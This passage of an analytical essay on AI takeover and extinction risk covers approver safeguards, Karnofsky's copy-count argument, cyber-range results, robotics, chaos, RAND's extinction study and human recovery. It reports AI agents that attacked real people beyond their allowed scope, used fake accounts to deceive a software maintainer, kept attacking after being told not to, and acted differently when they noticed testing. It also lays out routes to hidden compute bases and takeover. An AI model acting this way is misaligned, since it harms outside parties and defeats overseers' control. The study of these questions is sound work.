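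If the approvers react alike in only one case in ten, the chance of persuading all three is about 1.1%, eleven times what it would be if they reacted independently. With ten approvers, it would still be 1%. So after the first few people, choosing approvers who differ helps more than adding more of them. They could have different training and employers, and each could check the facts without using the system's summary.

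Even good approvers protect only the decisions that require their approval. A country has many laboratories, power stations, waterworks and software companies, and a system that could choose among them would look for one where a single employee can act alone. If 99 sites require three approvals and the hundredth requires one, the system's chance of success at the hundredth is still 10%. Requiring several approvals for every dangerous action would take years and a lot of money, and governments and companies would have to believe in the threat before they paid for it. Multiple approvals are much more practical for the decision to lift one system's restrictions than as a defence for a whole society.

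Adding approvers also does little good when, as in the Alice case, none of them can judge the request. A fourth approver would help only if they knew something the other three did not.

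## How far can a system reach from a computer?

An AI system with internet access can act without first persuading a gatekeeper. It can write to strangers, look for paid work and connect to other computers, and if one person refuses to help, it can try another. Sceptics object that it would still have no body, and that power depends on physical resources and institutions that people control.

### Winning by numbers

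*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes how AI could overpower humanity without superintelligence, which many other accounts rely on. Karnofsky imagines systems that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and assumes that for some reason they cooperate to overthrow humanity. He argues that they could win because there would be so many of them.

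The argument relies on the gap between the cost of training a system, which is the huge calculation that produces it, and the much smaller cost of running a copy. If training takes *C* operations and a copy needs *r* operations per second, the same amount of computing could keep copies running for a total of

*C*/*r* seconds.

Karnofsky assumes that *C* is 10³⁰ and *r* is 10¹⁴. Dividing *C* by *r* gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, which is enough to run about 317 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

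He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but chose values that fit human-level AI arriving by about 2036. He assumed that running the system takes a tenth of the computing in her central estimate, and that training it takes ten times the computing she expected to be available that year. A tenfold change in either number changes the answer tenfold, as the table shows.

| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
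|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 317,000 |

Even the 317,000 skilled workers in the last row would outnumber Google's workforce. But that is the size of a large company, whereas 317 million workers would be as many people as live in a large country.

The copies would also need chips and electricity. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws one kilowatt could run ten of Karnofsky's copies, so 317 million copies would need about 32 million chips and 32 gigawatts. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists the largest data center in operation at 946 megawatts. The copies would need more than thirty data centers of that size.

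Computing capacity is growing fast, however. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) estimates growth in the number of AI agents that all the chips sold so far could run. At 4.6-fold a year, that number would rise almost a hundredfold in three years, though Epoch AI expects growth to slow. These estimates make Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions easier to believe. But they describe what the chips' owners could run, and a hostile system would first have to gain access to the chips.

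Karnofsky treats his number as a starting point. At first, people of working age would still outnumber the copies by about sixteen to one, but the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip. But this growth continues only while a copy earns more than it costs to run, and hundreds of millions of new workers offering the same services would drive down the price of those services.

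He thinks keeping the number of AI systems small would not remove the danger. He describes a world with many computers and few AI systems using a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In such a world, a system that escaped could copy itself with little competition for the hardware. The argument therefore also applies to a system with limited means of acting, if it can earn money or get into other people's computers.

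### Earning money

The closest thing to a test of Karnofsky's remote worker is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents match or beat a human professional on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

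Despite a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, Fable 5.2 still falls short on more than half of the projects. If its successes were independent, it would complete five projects in a row to a professional standard only about 1% of the time, and a client might leave after an early failure. However, a system working for itself could choose the kinds of job it does best and charge less than a person would.

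The index also leaves out most of what freelancers must do to earn a living. The agent starts with a project, so it doesn't have to find a client, agree a price or chase a late payment, and nobody tries to take its earnings. Money in a bank account is a claim on the bank, which can ask customers to identify themselves and freeze the account if their answers are unsatisfactory.

### Getting into other computers

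Measured ability has risen fastest in breaking into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to defeat one of these, a small and weakly defended network. The hardest of the networks AISI built next, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that these two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

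GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, a cyber test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer.

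Twelve successes out of twelve make it likely that GPT-6.2 Astra would beat this network at least three times in four. The result is weaker evidence about other networks, for reasons Zorz (2026) gives in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and one of the usual protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A set-up mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, though real networks have set-up mistakes too.

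The most important limitation is that the network had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. If defenders had a 5% chance each hour of noticing and ending an attack, one lasting 15.4 hours would escape them about 45% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours about 11% of the time. Zero Energy tested whether the models could find a way in, but a real attacker would also have to avoid being detected and removed.

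Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, suggests that the second skill is lagging. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's individual exercises in attacking networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on the exercises in evasion, up from 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is somewhat at odds with the Zero Energy result. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can, among other things, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support that rating for both models. The two evaluations used different targets, and targets can be hardened to different degrees.

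### The July 2026 test

Zero Energy was a simulation. In an earlier AISI test, an AI system acted against a real person.

The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as it usually did at the time, and that the normal safeguards were off. The models were permitted to target only the simulated network, but no barrier enforced this limit. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs.

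In the worst incident, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project, into accepting it. The maintainer, whom the system had found on its own, spotted the malicious code and refused it. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes AISI as saying that it had never before seen unprompted deception of this severity against a real person.

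The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it had mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident. On a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet connection.

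As the investigators added more of these statements, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking, and with 16 added statements it attacked in every replay. When the investigators also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays. A misunderstanding therefore can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task, because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

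They then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
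| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero, but GPT-5.5 might do worse in a setting where attacks are easier.

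Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised far more often that their behaviour was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning described the results from its tools as fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. All the scenarios were security exercises, in which attacking something is the job, so they provide little evidence about how a model would behave on an ordinary task such as planning a holiday.

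Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the testers, unlike AISI in July, did not know that the system had an internet connection. They had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One of the four cases, from January, went unidentified until August.

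These five incidents are good evidence that a channel can allow more than its designers believe, and that a system can use it in ways they never intended. They are poor evidence for the rest of the pessimistic argument. Mythos 5's attack got no further after one informed person said no. A more capable system might have chosen a less careful maintainer or written better code, but these incidents don't show what such a system would do.

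### Moving things

Physical work remains much harder for AI systems than computer work, though the gap has narrowed. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

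GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. The robot could also add on an abacus. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A robot with these limitations is not close to being able to run a power station.

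However, a system may not need to control every finger if engineers have already programmed the movements. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected GPT Astra to a real robot of the same type and a library of ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The model only had to decide which skill to use and when. In a kitchen it had never seen, the robot gathered bags of coffee, threw away cartons of spoiled milk and fetched medicine that was out of view.

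Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that software limits today's robots more than hardware does. If so, a better model could make existing robots far more useful. They also expect more robots to exist the longer such a model takes to arrive. But somebody has to charge and repair those robots, and nobody was trying to obstruct the robot in either of these projects.

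### Could it keep what it gained?

AI systems can move things in the physical world through people who do errands for them and robots that can tidy kitchens. The objection that AI has no body is therefore wrong if it means that software cannot move anything, but it is much stronger if it means that a system's power depends on other people. A company owns a building because courts and police will enforce its title, and a server runs because somebody supplies electricity and replaces the parts that fail. Opponents of a hostile system could withdraw that support.

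Karnofsky compares AI systems without bodies to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He says we would be right to worry about those people, so we should also worry about a large population of such AI systems. The comparison is persuasive about the damage the AI systems could do, but less persuasive about who would win, because they would be running on machines in their opponents' buildings, while the people on the other planet would have power stations that we could not reach.

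Karnofsky accepts that the AI systems' task is harder because people could switch off the servers. The systems would need property that was safe from shutdown. In his scenario, either human allies own this property on paper, so that the authorities see nothing unusual, or the systems hide their activity on a company's own servers. Such a base could then grow until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

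On the earlier assumption of ten copies per kilowatt, a hidden base drawing 10 megawatts could run 100,000 copies. That is far fewer than 317 million, but it would still be a formidable research organisation, and the base would be much easier to pass off as an ordinary business than thirty giant data centres. The weak point in Karnofsky's scenario is the growth from a population this small to one that could win by numbers, because the base would have to buy more chips and electricity every month without anybody asking what they were for.

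Another objection is that many companies and governments have AI systems, so a hostile group of systems would face others that side with humans. Karnofsky thinks this offers little protection if AI systems everywhere have goals opposed to ours and cooperate with one another. That follows, but he assumes that they would cooperate. In the simulated scenarios that grew out of the July test, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. This is only a slight reason to doubt that every system would join in, since some of the well-behaved models may have held back because they noticed they were being tested.

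Existing measurements leave most of this question open. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) lists the abilities that earlier writers thought an AI system might need for a takeover: improving itself, planning against intelligent opposition, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and being economically productive. The system would also need dangerous goals. Baum judged that the language models of the time fell well short. Results on hacking and paid work have since made much of that judgment out of date. But planning against intelligent opposition still has the least evidence, because the freelance projects, the Zero Energy network and the robot tasks all lacked an opponent who fought back.

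A system would need that ability less if people had already put it in charge of the machines. Karnofsky expects this to happen by default because using AI is profitable. He imagines AI systems operating large numbers of cars, robots and perhaps military drones, which they could then use to defend territory. This is the most believable route to lasting physical power in his essay, and it begins with people building the equipment, handing it over and lifting the restrictions on what the systems can do.

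## Would the physical world stop it short of extinction?

An AI system in charge of cars, factories or drones would still need a plan that worked. Some sceptics think a superintelligence couldn't make one, because it couldn't foresee everything that mattered or know how an invention would behave before anybody built it. Others have examined whether any of the most destructive means available could kill all eight billion people.

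### Why chaotic systems resist prediction

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially, so that forecasts soon become useless. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives the example of a ball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces.

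If the uncertainty starts at ε and grows by a factor *k* with each step, and a forecast is useless once it reaches *D*, the forecast lasts for

log(*D*/ε) / log *k* steps.

Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely makes it possible to predict only about 4.3 more bounces (log 1,000 / log 5). Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe such gains as logarithmic returns. They add that quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, so even a superintelligence could not overcome the limit through better measurement.

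Weather is the classic example of a limit on prediction. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of useful simulation at about ten days, after which a guess based on past climate does better. But forecasts within those ten days could still be improved. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model that can give an extra day of warning. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

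An extra day of warning helps people who have to leave their homes, but it doesn't change the storm. The gain is consistent with the ten-day limit. It came from a better model of how storms behave, and nobody knows how much more forecasts can improve this way.

Chaos most undermines plans that depend on a long chain of events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers a story in which a confined AI system makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, and the system gets what it wanted. Such a plan would be fragile even without much chaos. If the system could predict each event with 90% reliability, a chain of 20 events would go as planned only about 12% of the time.

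A system that can watch what happens and respond has a much easier task. A pinball player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would only need to predict one bounce ahead. To keep the uncertainty from growing, each observation would have to cut it to a fifth, which takes at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. A system that makes one remark and then hears nothing can't make such corrections. Chaos therefore hinders a system with a narrow channel more than one with a wide channel.

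### Do good plans need good predictions?

The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos made planning impossible, people could not plan either, and they plainly can. To show that a superintelligence would do no better than humans, sceptics would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities in the world, which is hard to believe when science is still progressing. The essay adds that people can sometimes control a chaotic system without predicting it. For example, a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough will hold it upright.

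A planner can also avoid relying on unpredictable things. A farmer who can't predict next summer's rain, for instance, can build a reservoir. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay, made this point about oracles, arguing that people would ask them for plans that solve a problem, and a good plan would not depend on an impossible forecast. Heninger and Johnson note that the overall statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact course is not. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, for example, AI systems shifted average opinion without anyone predicting how a particular person would respond.

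This reply supports the claim of catastrophe much better than the claim of extinction. Someone who sets fire to a dry forest doesn't need to predict the fire's path, because almost any path will destroy a great many trees. But the last trees standing will have survived through some local accident, such as a stream or a change in the wind, and chaos makes such details hard to foresee. An attacker aiming for extinction would likewise have to find the survivors afterwards and deal with them one group at a time.

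In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman use chaos to make a different argument, about strategy. They distinguish short-term work, which people can judge when it is finished, from strategies whose results take years to appear. They expect AI systems to be far better than people at short-term work, but think that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term strategy because the world is too unpredictable. They think the contest that matters is between an AI system with long-term goals and people helped by short-term AI systems. Their example is a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers.

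They cite data from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above, although the executives earned three times as much. If intelligence helped as much in strategy as it does in medicine, one might expect the executives to have scored higher.

The data only weakly support a claim about superintelligence, because they compare people who differ by a third of a standard deviation. Nobody knows whether the same pattern would hold for a system far outside the human range. The comparison between the two companies is more persuasive, because it includes the AI help that humans would have. But it assumes that the AI engineers are on the human executive's side. Engineers with the same bad goals as the AI system running the rival company would be a liability.

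### Calculations that take too long

The laws of physics that govern ordinary materials are well known, and a superintelligence could look them up. Applying them is another matter. In quantum mechanics, an exact description of several electrons has to cover every combination of their positions. If a physicist divides space into 10 points in each of three dimensions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and *N* electrons have

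1,000ᴺ combinations.

The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Each electron multiplies the number of combinations by 1,000, so there are 10⁸⁴ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer with a million times more memory could handle only two more electrons.

Physicists avoid this problem by using approximations. Suppose a rough method takes a minute for 100 electrons and its running time grows with the cube of their number. It would take about two years for 10,000 electrons. A more accurate method that takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, and whose running time grows with the fourth power, would take about 19,000 years for 10,000. A computer a million times faster would cut that to about a week, so better hardware raises the limits on these methods, unlike the limit on the exact method.

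These figures apply to particular methods, and someone may find better ones. Quantum computers might also help with some of these problems. Researchers can rarely prove that no shortcut exists, so someone who argues that a superintelligence could not calculate something has usually shown only that nobody yet knows how to do it.

A designer rarely needs an exact answer. An engineer, for example, can build a bridge without describing its electrons. Approximations are a problem when a plan has many steps that rely on them, because errors in one step feed into the next. Information may also be missing. A perfect calculation for pure silicon would not describe a particular piece whose impurities nobody had measured. In such cases the planner has to test or measure the real thing.

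### Why new technology needs experiments

AI systems have become extremely good at calculations that start from known theory. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and other physicists considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average, and it solved 46 without web access. In several cases Chandra and colleagues first marked its answer wrong, then found that the error was in the expert's solution.

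But solving each of these problems means applying known techniques to a variation on existing work. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer appears only late in research, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into mathematics. They write that, as of October 2026, autonomous agents had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, agents were also poor at switching to a more promising problem when the first proved too hard, though they acknowledge that they can't quantify this impression.

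Major advances from AI have come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because progress in biology depends on laboratory work, as Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explains. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs attached to their intended targets, which included five different molecules. UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) puts the success rate at about 11%.

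An 11% success rate is impressive for a new design, but it also shows why experiments matter. Suppose an invention needs five new parts, and each design for a part has an independent 11% chance of working. The chance that all five work the first time is 0.11⁵, or about 1 in 62,000. If people can test the parts separately and a failure does no damage, they will need about nine attempts per part on average, or 45 in total, which is a few weeks' work.

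Pessimists have a strong reply, which is that people would run the experiments for the system. Alice, in the earlier example, wants a new technology, so she will test what the system suggests and tell it the results. Companies already do this. OpenAI could report a success rate for its proteins only because somebody had made them. A system can therefore get laboratory data without having its own laboratory, and what it learns from making a good medicine may also be useful for other purposes.

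The need for experiments would still slow the system down, because a two-year trial takes two years however many laboratories are running trials at once. People also choose which experiments to run. They would test a treatment for cancer, but would question a series of tests whose only apparent purpose was to cause harm. The system would have to learn what it needed from experiments that people wanted for other reasons, or deceive them about the purpose.

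Even with willing helpers, an attacker could not rehearse killing all humans. No smaller test could reproduce conditions such as the reactions of whole countries to the first deaths, and a failed attempt would warn everyone who survived it. The attacker would therefore face its own version of the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin*, since it too would have to get something enormous right without practice. This problem would be much milder for an attacker that needed only to win control and could stop or change course along the way.

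### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, is the most detailed attempt to work out whether an AI system could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and counted only the death of the whole species. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

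Nuclear weapons ranked as the least likely of the three to cause extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. There are too few warheads to hit every place where people live or to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

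RAND judged that engineered pathogens could probably be almost completely lethal, but that to cause extinction, an AI system would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's conclusion that "we cannot rule out the possibility" of extinction by this route.

Vermeer thinks people could survive an acceleration of ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable quotes the report as saying that this is "a true extinction threat" and could falsify the report's hypothesis, though the report found it unclear what an AI system would contribute. Producing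 that much gas would take a large chemical industry and would be difficult to hide from international monitors.

RAND concluded that an AI system would need all of the following to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing for long enough
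- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The persuasion and hacking results in earlier sections make the second and third requirements easier to imagine than they were in 2025, though nobody has shown either at close to this scale. The fourth looks furthest from being met, because language models can't reliably load a dishwasher through a robot, let alone repair power lines. According to The Sociable, RAND expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died.

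The study is valuable because it follows each scenario through and looks for obstacles. Its headline conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because overturning the hypothesis required a scenario that was *conclusively* an extinction threat, a very high bar for an event that has never happened. The team could not rule out one route and found another that might work if somebody had the factories. They also noted that an attacker could combine several methods, so three separate obstacles do not guarantee that humanity would survive.

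Critics of the study object that an advanced AI system need not limit itself to three methods that humans have thought of. This is fair, particularly for a superintelligence that could invent new technology, but nobody can estimate how likely an undescribed method is to succeed. The objection is a reason to be less confident in RAND's conclusion, but it is not evidence for the opposite conclusion.

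### Would a system already in control need to hurry?

The critics' more important objection is that RAND should have studied takeover rather than extinction. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they conquer. In May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered. An AI system could similarly take control by hurting a few people and frightening the rest. It could then cause extinction, if that were its goal, by any means and over any length of time.

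This weakens several obstacles RAND identified. A system in control of the world would not have to conceal a chemical industry, because nobody could inspect it. Isolated communities could not hide for ever. The system could keep people alive to run the power stations until it had machines to replace them, so it would not have to meet the fourth requirement immediately.

But the objection assumes that the system can become a strong power, which is the step that most needs an argument when its means of acting are limited. The Germans who bombed Rotterdam had an air force, and their army was already in the country. Their example supports the claim that a strong power can subdue many people by killing a few, but it doesn't show how a system that starts with a text channel would become such a power. The comparison also assumes that control, once gained, lasts. The occupation of the Netherlands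 ended after five years. The Dutch had allies abroad, and humanity as a whole would have none, but a ruler can also lose control through mistakes, breakdowns or resistance from within.

A simple formula helps to separate the two arguments. Let *c* be the chance that an AI system gains lasting control, *a* the chance of extinction if it does, and *b* the chance that it causes extinction if it does not. The total chance of extinction by AI is

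*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*.

RAND's study is mostly about *b*, and the critics are right that a small *b* does not make the total small. If *c* were 2%, *a* 50% and *b* 0.1%, the total would be about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the first term, *c* × *a*. But that term can never be larger than *c*. If *c* were only 0.01% and *b* still 0.1%, the total would be about 0.1% even if a system in control were certain to kill everyone. These numbers are only illustrations. A system in control would have plenty of time, which is a reason to raise the estimate of *a* but not of *c*.

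The critics could answer that only *c* matters, since permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe whether or not anybody died. They would be right, so extinction is less central to the debate than RAND's title suggests. The difficulty of killing everyone also wouldn't stop a system from taking permanent control without trying to kill everyone.

### What could survivors rebuild?

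A catastrophe could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The table below starts from a population of 8.2 billion and shows how long the survivors would take to reach a billion again, roughly the world population in 1800, at two steady growth rates. Over the long run, preindustrial populations usually grew more slowly than the lower rate.

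| Share who die | Survivors | Years to reach a billion at 1% a year | Years at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | 20 | 200 |
| 99% | 82 million | 250 | 2,500 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 710 | 7,100 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 1,170 | 11,700 |

Even in the last row, recovery comes within 12,000 years, which is short compared with the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed. Such a catastrophe would be an immense tragedy for those who died and for many generations of survivors, but it need not be permanent.

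The numbers are optimistic because they depend on the survivors being one population. 8,200 people living in the same valley might well have descendants in a thousand years, but if they were scattered around the world in a thousand groups of about eight, most of the groups would probably die out. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population that can no longer sustain itself from one that is already extinct, and say that inferring the second from the first requires explicit biological and technological assumptions. For instance, survivors might find one another. If they couldn't, the point of no return would have passed decades before the last death.

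A small population would also be fragile. The Sociable quotes RAND's warning that survivors "will be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe", so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first one. The review *Extinction of the human species* adds that some past natural cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now.

The survivors' risk of extinction depends on how quickly they multiply. Suppose 5,000 people remain, and until they number a million, each century brings a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill them all. At 1% growth a year, they reach a million in about 530 years, and the chance of extinction on the way is about 5%. At 0.1% growth, they need about 5,300 years, and the chance rises to about 41%. Stored seeds, tools and medical knowledge could therefore greatly reduce the risk by helping the population grow faster, which shortens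 the dangerous period.

Rebuilding a population is easier than rebuilding an industrial civilisation. A modern chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers, and a few thousand survivors could not run one even with the manuals. But farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people could develop them again. Survivors would also know that electricity and vaccines were possible, and they would find refined metal in the ruins. However, people have already used much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution might have to rely on wood, water and wind for much longer than the first.

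The condition of the world after a disaster may matter more than the number of dead. A pandemic would leave fields, libraries and workshops intact. A nuclear war would burn many libraries and ruin harvests for years, but not permanently. Extreme heating could outlast any store of food, because greenhouse gases could stay in the air for so long. Even if a million people survived the first year, their descendants might have nowhere to live a century later.

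The AI system itself is a further obstacle to recovery that survivors of an asteroid or a natural plague would not face. If the system stops working when the power fails, survivors can rebuild without opposition. If it can run its own power stations, replace its chips and move about the world, it can keep hunting them or prevent them from becoming strong enough to challenge it. RAND's fourth requirement, the ability to carry on without people, is therefore as important for permanent collapse as for extinction.

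A system with the goal of outlasting humanity would have a reason to wait until machines could maintain themselves, because killing its maintainers any earlier would also destroy the system. This gives people some protection until then. It doesn't protect them from a person who uses an AI system to do terrible harm, or from a system whose goals don't depend on its own survival. Either could cause mass death while machines still depend on people, as they do today, but the survivors would then be free to rebuild.

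## Could people notice and undo the damage in time?

People trying to stop a catastrophe while it is still small may have only days, even if survivors might have centuries to rebuild afterward. They have to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, decide what to do, stop the harm from spreading and repair the damage. A delay at any step usually delays the rest, although people can sometimes change the order. For example, a hospital can disconnect an infected computer before anyone knows who infected it.

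### Two small harms that took months to find

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI that was researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents that the Australian government released.

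| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

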